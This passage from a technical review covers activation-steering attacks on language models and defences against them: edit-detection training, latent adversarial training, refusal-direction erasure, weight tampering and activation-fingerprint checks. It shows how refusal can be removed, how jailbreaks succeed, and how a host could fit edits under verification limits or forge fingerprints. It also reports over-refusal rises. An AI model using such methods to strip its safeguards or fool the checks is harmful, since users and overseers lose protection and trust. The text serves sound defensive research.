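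The shared direction could be a side effect of the edit, so the researchers tested whether it causes the report. They fitted a formula that predicts the final difference from the steering vector v:

Δ ≈ Av + b

Here A is a matrix, which can rotate and stretch v, and b is a vector that stays the same for every concept. Both were fitted on 140 concepts. For 28 new concepts, the predicted difference had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the actual difference, compared with 0.44 for a formula that could only rescale v.

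They then skipped the edit at layer 28 and added the predicted difference directly at layer 41. The model's probability of reporting an edit was 0.503, almost the same as the 0.502 after an ordinary edit at layer 28. Adding the original steering vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, and random noise of the same length gave 0.309, both below the level for an unedited run. The steering vector therefore doesn't trigger a report by itself, and the layers between the edit and the answer are essential to producing one.

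The reported cosine of 0.31 for predicting with only a constant vector, b, is hard to reconcile with this account. If each new concept's final difference has a cosine of about 0.75 with the average difference, using that average as the constant should have scored about 0.75. The researchers may have taken b from the full formula instead of fitting it alone, which could explain the mismatch. Otherwise, the concepts may share less than 0.75 suggests.

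Detection does not seem to depend on any single part of the model. Disabling the five most important attention heads at any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%. When the researchers held the attention layers' output at its unedited values for three concepts, the signal mostly faded gradually, and eliminating it required holding the output at all the layers from 29 to 41. The detector would therefore be hard to disable by damaging one component. But its signal ends up largely in one direction, so an attacker who can edit late activations could try to cancel it there. This would be similar to holding Gemma3-27B's gates at their normal values, which suppressed most of that model's reports.

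The training seems to have redirected an ability the model already had. The original Gemma model also transforms steering vectors predictably, with a cosine of 0.79 between the predicted and actual differences on new concepts, but adding the original model's predicted difference to the trained model doesn't produce a report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* similarly suggests that the permanent vector trained for Gemma3-27B mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects. That vector raised the share of edits that the model both reported and correctly named by 54.7 percentage points, without fundamentally changing where in the model detection took place.

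Training could also leave a model too ready to say yes. For the "anger" vector, the transformed edit in the trained Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured the token "Yes" and suppressed "No". To avoid this problem in small models, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) uses tests that a general shift towards "Yes" can't affect. Such a shift wouldn't by itself explain the trained models' success at naming concepts, although a concept vector can push a model to write about the concept. For an alarm, it matters more that the model doesn't say yes in unedited runs.

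### Reporting an edit without resisting it

A model that can report an edit might be expected to resist it, for example by ignoring the push or refusing to answer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this with 150 factual questions, adding a vector to push the model towards a particular wrong answer to each. All five models they tested became more susceptible after training:

| Model | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after training |
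|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

These figures are averages over six edit strengths and count only the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce. This scoring accounts for part of the rise, because strong edits often made the original models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the targeted answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent under the same edits and disproportionately gave the targeted answer. So the original models sometimes avoided that answer because they broke down, rather than because they resisted the edit.

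The data cover only five models, show no clear pattern, and don't support the researchers' suggestion that learning to detect edits may itself increase susceptibility. The researchers point to Gemma, which had the largest rise in susceptibility and, they say, the strongest detection. But Qwen 2.5 32B detected more edits than Gemma and had only about half the rise, while Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% and had the smallest rise.

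The safety results are more worrying. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built a vector from 50 pairs of examples in which a model complied with or refused harmful requests. They added it to the original and trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on 100 requests from AdvBench:

| Strength of the vector | Original model complied | Trained model complied |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
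| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Even without an edit, the trained model answered 23% of harmful requests. At the highest strength, the vector raised that rate by 32 percentage points, while it raised the original model's rate by 18. The training therefore weakened refusal and made the attack more effective. The researchers counted compliance by matching phrases in the replies, so the figures may include replies that didn't refuse but gave no useful help.

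The paper offers two explanations. One is that the model uses separate computations to report an edit and to write its answer. The shared direction leads to words such as "I detect", but nothing feeds back to cancel the edit's effect on other answers. This is plausible, and not very surprising, because the training rewarded the model only for reporting edits, never for answering correctly despite them. It explains why detection didn't help, but not why the trained models did worse.

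Their other explanation, that fine-tuning itself weakens safety training, accounts for that better. They cite earlier findings that even light fine-tuning can make a model refuse less, and the jump from 1% to 23% happened with no edit for the model to detect. Researchers could measure how much of the damage comes from learning to detect edits by training another copy for equally long on the ordinary instructions alone. If that copy also answered about 23% of harmful requests, the detection examples would not be the cause.

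General ability also fell, more severely in Gemma than in the Qwen models. Gemma's score dropped from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

A host can reduce this damage by multiplying the adapter's changes to the weights by a number below 1. At 0.9, Gemma still detected every edit in the test and its GSM8K score recovered to 33.2%. The researchers call this setting favourable, but this score was less than half of the original. At 0.7, GSM8K recovered to 66.5%, but detection fell to 77%. Neither setting would suit a service whose customers expect the original model's abilities.

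### Keeping the detector separate

These side effects arise because the same weights answer users and detect edits. A separate detector, such as a linear probe that reads the model's activations, doesn't change the weights, so it can't weaken refusal or mathematical ability. It can also check every request without anyone questioning the model, and the host can adjust its threshold to get an acceptable false-positive rate. The signal formula describes this kind of linear test and doesn't require the test to run inside the model.

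A host could also use the trained model as the separate detector. Because the adapter is an add-on, the original model could answer users while a second copy with the adapter answered only questions about edits. This would work for checking a steering vector supplied in a file, since the host can add the vector to both copies. The setup wouldn't reveal a secret edit to the copy that serves users unless the attacker also edited the detector.

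A detector separate from the model would avoid the side effects, but it could still miss attacks that use unfamiliar directions, as the trained models did, if it were trained only on concept vectors with random noise labelled as normal. It also wouldn't make the model more resistant. An alarm protects users only if the host stops the run or discards the reply, so a customer can't rely on it if the host is making the edit.

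## Training models to withstand edits

Since learning to report edits doesn't teach a model to resist them, some researchers train for resistance directly. They edit a model's activations during training and reward it for behaving well despite the edits. Models trained this way resist many jailbreak prompts, and one version also resists random edits like those in its training. There is much less evidence that they resist deliberately chosen edits. An attacker who can change the weights can also often undo the protection.

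### Latent adversarial training

The main method is latent adversarial training, where "latent" refers to the activations inside the model. It has two parts. One searches for the edit, within a size limit, that most damages the model's behaviour. The other updates the weights so that the model behaves well despite that edit. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the combined problem in essentially this form:

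min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L(g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is the reply the developer wants, and θ is the model's weights. f_θ is the model up to the edited layer, and g_θ is the rest. The edit δᵢ can be no longer than ε. The loss L is high when the model gives yᵢ a low probability.

A training step on a harmful request begins by running the model up to the chosen layer. The training program then uses gradients over several rounds to find an edit that makes a refusal less likely, shortening the edit to length ε whenever it exceeds that limit. It then holds the edit fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to make the refusal more likely. The next step needs a new search because the old edit may no longer be the most damaging one.

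Suppose a model refuses whenever the score w · h is above 4, where w = (0.6, 0.8) and h is the activation. A harmful request with activation (3, 4) has a score of 5, a margin of 1 above the threshold. Because w has length 1, an edit of length 2 can lower the score by at most 2. The edit (−1.2, −1.6) does this, lowering the score to 3, so the model answers.

Suppose that after many training steps the threshold has fallen to 2.5. The same edit now fails, because a score of 3 is still above the threshold. The margin has grown to 2.5, but an edit of length 3 would still succeed. The model also now refuses a harmless question with a score of 3, which it used to answer. To limit this over-refusal, developers mix ordinary requests into the training, which pushes training toward raising the scores of harmful requests instead of lowering the threshold for all requests.

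Casper and colleagues designed the method to protect models against prompts and hidden triggers that nobody had thought to include in training. They explicitly exclude attackers with access to activations from the threats they consider. They edit activations because a single edit can stand in for many such prompts. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) gives some support for this idea. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, successful prompt attacks shifted activations in much the same direction as removing the refusal direction does.

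### The targeted version of 2024

The original search looks for any edit that makes the wanted reply unlikely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a specific target, such as a helpful answer to a harmful request. If ỹᵢ is that unwanted reply, the search becomes

min_{δᵢ} L(g_θ(f_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ),

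with the same kind of size limit. They edited only the prompt's tokens, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each layer. They combined this with edits to the vectors that enter the first layer, and with ordinary refusal training, which makes refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are the attack success rates for the second model:

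| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With activation edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (automated string search, like GCG) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many examples in the prompt | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

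The true rates may be lower, since Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases their automated judge was wrong about most of the replies it marked as successes. None of these attacks edits activations, so the table shows protection against text attacks only.

The training took nine times as much compute as refusal training alone, but less than 1/700 as much as an earlier defence that trains on automatically generated attack prompts. The Llama-3 model's MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

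In later tests by Chen and colleagues, however, latent adversarial training raised the share of harmless questions that Llama-3-8B refused from 7.4% to 38.4%. The questions came from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions close to the boundary of what a model should refuse. The earlier test questions were probably too easy to reveal the problem.

### Erasing refusal from a trained model

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested the method against a real activation attack. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat: the ordinary chat model, one trained with untargeted edits at layer 4, and one trained with edits to the vectors entering the first layer. They computed a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, erased it at every layer, and tried 520 harmful requests. The table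 gives the share that each model still refused:

| Source of the refusal direction | Ordinary model | Trained on first-layer inputs | Trained at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model under attack | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| The ordinary model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| The model trained at layer 4 | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that training at layer 4 made the model more vulnerable to directions computed from its own activations. In the first row, this model does refuse less often than the one trained on first-layer inputs, but its difference from the ordinary model could be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

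An attacker who can edit activations can also use a direction taken from another model. The direction from the layer-4 model was the most effective against all three models. When it was erased, the ordinary model refused 10.8% of requests and the layer-4 model refused 16.9%, so by this measure the training helped a little. The model trained on first-layer inputs lost most of its apparent strength, which came from its own activations giving a poorer estimate of the direction to erase.

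The layer-4 direction probably works so well because the training concentrated refusal in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the ordinary model. Abbas and colleagues had expected the training to spread refusal out. Training on refusals with more varied opening words might spread it out, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that such refusals can weaken attacks that erase refusal.

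These results cover one model and the untargeted method. The targeted version, which makes edits at four layers, might do better. But even the best of the three models complied with more than 80% of harmful requests under the strongest attack.

### Training on random edits at fragile layers

Gu and colleagues trained on random edits instead of searching for damaging ones. Their method, Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training (LAPT), starts from 4,862 successful cases of their random-edit attack on eight models. Each case records a harmful request and a layer where a random edit turned a safe reply into an unsafe one. They used 60% of the cases for training and the rest for testing. For each training case, they added a random vector rescaled to the length of the activation at the recorded layer, and trained the model to still give its original reply.

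They ran only 20 training steps per model. Afterwards they averaged the new weights with the original ones, giving the new weights as large a share as they could, up to 50%, while keeping accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, within 5 percentage points of the original. They tested six models, three of them with safety training:

| Model | Share of new weights | Attack success at the weakest layer | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
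|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50% | 60% → 28% | 76% → 75% | 72% → 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 50% | 36% → 13% | 91% → 87% | 84% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 35% → 30% | 82% → 79% | 78% → 78% |

On the three base models, success at the weakest layer fell from between 33% and 44% to between 20% and 25%.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct probably gained little because its 10% share discards most of what the model learned. The CommonsenseQA scores are a poor measure of side effects because Gu and colleagues chose the share to protect them. The mathematics scores, which fell by 1 to 4 points in these three models, are a better measure.

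The split between training and test cases may also make the results look better than they should. All the cases come from the same 100 requests, and it is unclear from the description of the split whether the same requests appear in both halves. If they do, the model could have learned to refuse those particular requests.

Gu and colleagues therefore also tried 420 other AdvBench requests and a second collection, HEx-PHI. Qwen's attack success rate fell from 7.4% to 1.9% on AdvBench and from 62.8% to 15.7% on HEx-PHI. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell only from 45.5% to 44.5% and from 37.1% to 33.4%. They don't say whether they edited activations in these tests. They seem to have done so, at least for Llama, because the unedited model had answered very few AdvBench requests in their earlier experiments.

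They did not measure over-refusal. Arithmetic and common-sense questions can't reveal it because even an overcautious model has no reason to refuse them. The training data consists of harmful requests with disturbed activations, so a safety-trained model might learn to refuse whenever its activations look disturbed, even when a user has authorised the steering.

This hidden side effect can also be large in other kinds of safety training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained a base version of Gemma-2-9B with a method that compares preferred and rejected replies. The success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 72.1% to zero, but refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 0.4% to 31.6%.

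### Training a separate network on simulated attacks

Chen and colleagues, in *Steering Beyond the Support*, left the model's weights alone and trained a small extra network to correct its activations. The network, f, assigns a number to every activation and learns to give higher numbers to activations that lead to refusal. When the model runs, the defence repeatedly pushes the activation in whichever direction raises that number fastest:

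h⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ᵏ⁾ + η∇f(h⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here η is the step size, and they used 20 steps. Because the push depends on the activation, the network can learn to correct an attack strongly while barely changing an ordinary request.

Training alternates between two steps, as in latent adversarial training. The first step simulates jailbroken activations by adding vectors to the model's activations on harmful requests it refuses. The search for these vectors needs no examples of real jailbreaks. It looks for 512 vectors that cause large, consistent changes at a later layer and that the current network corrects only weakly. The second step trains the network to push the simulated activations back towards refusal while leaving harmless activations unchanged.

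The vectors are chosen edits. In an initial test without the defence, an average of 148 of the 512 vectors made Llama-3-8B give a harmful answer to a given request. For Mistral-7B, the average was 267.

Chen and colleagues tested the finished defence on six kinds of jailbreak prompt, not on activation edits. They scored replies with StrongReject, which measures how far a reply helps with a harmful request, and averaged the scores over the six attacks. They ran the same tests on the targeted version of latent adversarial training:

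| Measure | Version | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness under attack | Original | 14.9% | 59.7% | 33.3% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 5.1% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| | Extra network | 4.0% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
| Over-refusal on OR-Bench | Original | 7.4% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 38.4% | 32.3% | 28.3% |
| | Extra network | 16.6% | 20.7% | 23.3% |
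| GSM8K | Original | 78.3% | 43.0% | 89.9% |
| | Latent adversarial training | 76.0% | 41.5% | 85.0% |
| | Extra network | 77.0% | 42.6% | 85.9% |

The extra network was slightly better at stopping prompt attacks, and its main advantage was lower over-refusal. That comparison may be unfair because Chen and colleagues included 500 OR-Bench samples in the network's training data, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues preserved helpfulness with general chat data. Even with those samples, the network raised over-refusal on Mistral-7B from 1.7% to 20.7%.

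The defense held up reasonably well against attackers who adapt their prompts to it. On Mistral-7B, GCG scored 63.3% against the original model and 7.1% against the defended one. The score rose to 12.6% when the search for an attack string took the network into account, and to 15.5% when the search also targeted activations that the network corrects only weakly.

These results can't be compared directly with LAPT's because Gu and colleagues measured resistance to random activation edits, while Chen and colleagues measured resistance to prompts. An attacker who can edit activations could also add a vector after the layer where the network makes its correction.

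### Unfamiliar edits, other layers and larger edits

Gu and colleagues did not test their trained models against their own gradient edits, so it is unknown whether LAPT protects against chosen edits. It would do very little in the simple example with one refusal score. With 4,096-entry activations, a random edit of length 2 typically changes the score by 2/64, or about 0.03. The original margin of 1 already withstands that, so the model would learn almost nothing from random edits, and a chosen edit of the same length would still succeed.

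LAPT's edits are much larger, but a chosen edit only 5% as long would still typically move activations about three times as far along the refusal direction. However, random edits probably don't break refusal by moving activations along that direction. A model that learns to cope with the wider disturbance they cause might also resist some chosen edits.

Casper and colleagues compared the two kinds of training edit at equal length. In an image classifier, training on chosen edits gave the best combinations of normal accuracy and robustness to new attacks. In a text classifier, training on chosen edits was better mainly where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced. These results favour training on chosen edits, but they are only indirect evidence about activation attacks because the study tested robustness to altered inputs and hidden triggers.

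Chosen training edits can also be too narrow. When Chen and colleagues simulated only activations that make the model start its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement, the resulting defence covered fewer kinds of jailbreak than the one trained on varied directions. A developer would probably do best to combine several kinds of chosen edit with random ones.

Protection at one layer doesn't necessarily extend to others. Training with edits at layer 4 can teach the layers after it to correct the disturbance, but an edit at layer 20 bypasses most of them. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that image classifiers trained against altered images still had highly vulnerable inner layers. Sheshadri and colleagues found that editing several layers during training usually worked better than editing one.

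LAPT covers many layers because its training cases come from every layer where the random attack succeeded. After training, the weakest layer was a different one in all six models, but attacks there succeeded less often than attacks on the old weakest layer had before training, so the training did more than move the weak point. These results don't show whether protection spreads to layers left out of training. Testing that would require excluding some layers from training and then attacking them.

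None of these studies reports results for attacks with longer edits than those used in training. Gu and colleagues used the same length in training and in attacks, and Chen and colleagues tested prompts instead of edits. Casper and colleagues also kept the edited values within the range of the current batch of training examples, which an attacker doesn't have to do. A chosen edit should exceed any margin if it is long enough, as in the example, though very long edits can reduce the reply to nonsense.

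Even if training doesn't prevent an attack, it could make a chosen edit easier to detect for anyone monitoring the activations, by forcing the attacker to use a longer one. In the example, training raised the length needed to break refusal from just over 1 to just over 2.5. That increase would make the squared Mahalanobis shift about six times as large, provided that the training didn't change how much the activations normally vary.

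### An attacker who can change the weights

Latent adversarial training and LAPT store their protection in the weights. Someone who can change the weights can fine-tune the model on harmful answers or remove the refusal direction from the weight matrices. If the original model is public, using that instead is often easier. The averaging step in LAPT shows how directly the protection depends on the weights, because returning them all the way to their original values removes it completely. Chen and colleagues' extra network is even easier to defeat, because anyone who controls the program can leave it out.

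Fine-tuning can quickly reverse unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained unlearned models repeatedly on just two examples of the forgotten material. On average, the models regained 75% of the score they had lost when the unlearning had not included latent adversarial training, and 60% when it had.

A later study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found no such benefit. The researchers used an unlearning method called RMU to reduce a model's score on hazardous biology questions from 70% to 26%. The best of six attacks on the model's activations or weights brought the score back to 57%. With latent adversarial training added, the score was 32% after unlearning and 64% after the best attack. The best attack therefore recovered about 70% of the lost score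 without the extra training and 84% with it.

The two studies probably disagree because Che and colleagues tried several attacks and kept the strongest result. They also found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. Refusal should be at least as easy to undo, since a model that refuses still has the knowledge.

Some defences make fine-tuning harder but don't prevent other changes to the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) examined two of them, TAR and SEAM. Removing a refusal direction from the weights jailbroke the protected models without fine-tuning.

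Training a behaviour in earlier doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes models that learn during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, to let users control which concepts appear in their text. Subtracting a concept's direction from the activations, as an attacker might, weakened this control about as much as it weakened control added by steering after training.

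Training for resistance makes most sense when the attacker can supply an edit but can't change the weights, as when a user loads a poisoned steering vector into a trusted model. The targeted method suits this case because it trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests under an edit, without training it to ignore all edits. For example, a vector for lowercase writing could still work on ordinary requests. To check this, a developer could load clean and poisoned versions of the same vector into a trained model, then measure how often it answers harmful requests and how often it writes in lowercase.

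## Checking activations by recomputing them

A defender with a copy of the model can look for an edit by running the model again on the same input and comparing the two sets of activations. This is different from testing whether an activation looks typical, since an edited activation can be typical without being the one the model computes from that input.

If the correct activation is h and the host's is h + αv, they differ by αv, whichever direction v points in. The host therefore can't hide an edit by choosing a high-variance direction, as it could if the test only checked whether activations look typical. The comparison would catch every edit if two honest runs always agreed exactly, but in practice they don't.

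### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost never matches what the model would compute from any prompt, including the one the user sent.

The number of possible prompts is finite, so at a given layer they produce a finite set of points in a continuous space. Suppose an activation has only one entry and three prompts produce the values 1.0, 2.3 and 4.1. Adding 0.5 gives 1.5, 2.8 and 4.6, none of which matches an original value. Only six shifts (±1.3, ±1.8 and ±3.1) would turn one original value into another, and a shift drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being one of them.

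Unlike a random vector, a real steering vector is computed from the same weights as the activations, so the weights might guarantee that a steered activation matches another prompt's activation. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two activations as a function of the weights. They assume that the model's components are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that GELU, a common MLP function, satisfies. The squared distance is then either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, much as a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has only finitely many roots. So for each pair of prompts, they need to find only one choice of weights for which the distance isn't zero.

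The proof also assumes that the weights were drawn at random from an ordinary distribution, such as a Gaussian, and then trained for a finite number of steps. It relies on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which showed by similar reasoning that different prompts almost surely produce different activations.

The proof assumes that, within each of the two sets of prompts used to compute a difference-in-means vector, no token position holds the same token in every prompt. Mishra and colleagues say this is true of all practical sets, but that is doubtful because chat prompts share formatting tokens, and Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions at those tokens. The result probably still holds, because the shared tokens appear in both sets and their effects should largely cancel in the subtraction.

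An attacker could also pick a vector that moves one activation exactly onto another prompt's. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding the same vector at the next token would almost surely not produce another exact match. They don't cover an attacker who uses a different vector at each token, who could replace all the activations with those that another prompt produces. Recomputing the activations from the true prompt would still expose the edit.

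### The tests on three models

Mishra and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They used one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.

They tried to recover prompts from activations using SipIt, an algorithm from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary in the first position until one produces the observed activation, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

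This failure is weak evidence for the general result. The first activation depends only on the first token, so it has only as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens, and almost any shift would produce an activation that matches none of them. The researchers got a more informative result when they accepted the nearest token at each position. This mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model responded to it as if unsteered, so the edits had not moved the activations close to those of some other prompt.

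They also tested whether longer prompts could imitate steering, by placing up to 64 harmful requests with answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, the Llama model began to answer harmful requests, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Long prompts and steering apparently produce similar behaviour in different ways.

Mishra and colleagues found direct evidence that latent adversarial training can stop a text attack and still leave a model open to steering. They tried 572 harmful requests on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way. The text attack, which forced replies to begin with "Here", never succeeded, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrases, so some of the successful replies may have been useless.

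### Why the proof isn't a detector

The proof only rules out exact matches. It doesn't show how far a steered activation is from the nearest one that a prompt could produce. Even without steering, recomputed activations don't match exactly, because computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In their tests, Mishra and colleagues processed inputs in batches, which alters the rounding, so they counted a token as a match if its distance was about ten times smaller than the next-best token's.

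Rounding also undermines the assumption of a continuous space. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while a token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits. There are therefore more prompts of 4,300 tokens than possible values of one such activation, so some prompts must share a value. Mishra and colleagues leave rounding out of the proof, but they got similar results with a Llama model whose weights they reduced to 4 bits.

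Nobody could search all possible prompts, and a defender who has the true prompt doesn't need to. The result gives no reason to expect chosen edits to be harder to detect than random ones, because Mishra and colleagues prove it for both kinds of edit.

### Comparing compact fingerprints

A user or auditor can check a host by running a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and finished reply together. This takes one pass instead of one per generated token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that it often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation.

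The checker also needs to know what the host computed. One final-layer activation from Llama-3.1-8B takes 8,192 bytes. Sending one for every token would use a lot of bandwidth, so the host sends a compact fingerprint instead.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the host takes the final layer's activation once every 32 tokens, finds its 128 largest entries by magnitude, and encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. The checker recomputes the activation, finds its 128 largest entries, and compares their values with those the host encoded.

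Karvonen and colleagues propose two checks. In one of them, Activation-DiFR, the host and checker use a shared random seed to generate the same k × d matrix P, where d is the number of entries in an activation and k is much smaller than d. The host sends the fingerprint f = Pa of its activation a. The checker computes f̂ = Pâ from its own activation â and measures the distance ‖f − f̂‖. Random projections approximately preserve relative distances, so a larger difference between the activations usually gives a larger distance between the fingerprints.

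Token-DiFR checks the host's tokens and needs no fingerprint. Many programs choose each token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. A checker with the same seed can draw the same random numbers and see whether it gets the same token. If the tokens differ, it records the gap between their totals.

| Check | Data sent per token | Changes tested | Main result |
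|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | About 8 bytes | Model, system prompt, numerical precision | No errors in the main tests |
| Activation-DiFR | Under 1 to 30 bytes, depending on hardware and accuracy | Mainly numerical precision | Detected 4-bit weights from 2 to 4 tokens |
| Token-DiFR | None beyond the reply | Numerical precision, random seed, sampling settings and bugs | Detected 4-bit weights from 300 to 1,000 tokens |

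The ranges for 4-bit weights depend on how strictly one measures success. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR had an AUROC of 0.9997 using two tokens, but 0.985 on a stricter version that counts only false-positive rates below 1%. With four tokens, both were 1.000. Token-DiFR scored 0.9993 and 0.977 with 300 tokens, and 1.000 on both with 1,000 tokens.

For a 13-billion-parameter model, Ong and colleagues found that their method took the host an extra 0.26 milliseconds per token and that checking took 81 milliseconds. Their error rate of zero deserves some caution because they set the limits after examining the errors in honest runs. They also say that small changes to a prompt or to the weights would be much harder to detect.

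Neither study tested an activation edit. The closest case is a hidden system prompt, which also changes a reply without the user's knowledge. When Ong and colleagues added a short instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 of the 128 values failed one of the comparisons, well over the limit of 38. A steering vector with an equally obvious effect on the text might well fail the check too, but one with a subtler effect might not.

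### How large an edit could pass

Suppose activations have length 100, and rounding error between two machines running the unmodified model typically has length 1. The checker allows differences of length up to 2. An edit of length r is nearly at right angles to the rounding error, so the total difference is about √(r² + 1). This is within the tolerance if r is at most √3, or about 1.7, so an edit 1.7% as long as the activation could still pass.

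That limit is the same for chosen and random edits, but a chosen edit can have a much larger effect within it. In experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues, the edits that broke refusal were at least half as long as the activation. Edits that large would be about 30 to 60 times the limit, though a carefully chosen edit might work at a much shorter length.

A checker could lower the limit by averaging the differences across tokens. If the host adds the same vector at every token, that vector remains in the average, while independent rounding errors largely cancel. Over 100 tokens, the typical error falls from 1 to 0.1, and a tolerance of 0.2 would then let through edits no larger than about 0.17. This would require fingerprints from the layer where the edit was made, and rounding errors with no consistent direction. Karvonen and colleagues instead average distances,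 which discards the direction of each difference.

TOPLOC's limits leave more room for an edit designed to pass them. In the number format that Ong and colleagues used, a value has an exponent, which sets its power of two, and a mantissa, which divides the range up to the next power into 128 steps. Where the exponents match, the mantissas may differ by up to 10 steps on average, with a median of up to 8. Eight steps are about 3% to 6% of a value, so an edit could change most of the checked values by that much.

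Up to 38 of the 128 exponents may also differ by any amount. If the machines otherwise agreed, a host could double 38 of the largest entries and still pass. It could also change the other 3,968 entries of a 4,096-entry activation, as long as none became large enough to join the top 128. These examples assume an edit to the final layer. An edit to an earlier layer would be harder to keep within the limits, because later layers would spread its effects over many entries.

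A stricter limit would catch smaller edits but could reject honest hosts. The worst honest run that Ong and colleagues report had 28 exponent mismatches. Differences in hardware and software also reduce agreement between honest runs. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that almost 100% of tokens matched when both sides used the same set-up, but only 97% matched with an older graphics processor and 95% with different inference software. They left that software out of their main baseline because its errors were about as large as those from one of the changes they wanted to detect.

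### When the host forges the fingerprint

A dishonest host can generate a reply with edited activations, then run the unedited model over the finished text and send the fingerprints from that second run, which would match the checker's. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, activation fingerprints can show only that the activations fit the text, not that the model generated the text honestly.

They argue that a host can't save money by running a cheaper model and forging the activation fingerprints, since it would have to run the full model anyway to forge them. But a host that wants to steer the model isn't trying to save money, and the extra pass costs it little. Activation fingerprints are more useful when the host is honest and someone else makes the edit, for example through a compromised add-on that doesn't control the fingerprinting code.

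Checking the tokens makes forgery harder. If an edit turns a refusal into an answer beginning with "Here", the checker should find that the unedited model would have chosen a different first token. In honest Llama-3.1-8B runs on matching hardware, only about one token in 100,000 fell short of the checker's choice by more than 4.3. That figure excludes tokens too improbable for the checker to consider, which made up about 0.04% of honest tokens. Roughly 11% of honest 300-token replies would contain at least one of these, so a single one isn't proof of an edit.

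Later tokens may provide less evidence, because the checker feeds the host's own text into the model and a reply that starts by complying tends to continue that way. Averaging over the whole reply could then hide a few suspicious tokens at the start. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar problem with a sampling bug that affected 1% of tokens, and solved it by counting only the most extreme shortfalls. They still needed 10,000 tokens to detect the bug perfectly on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

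Cryptographic proofs could establish that a host performed the stated computation, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that a proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days to produce and 18 days to check.

### What the checker needs

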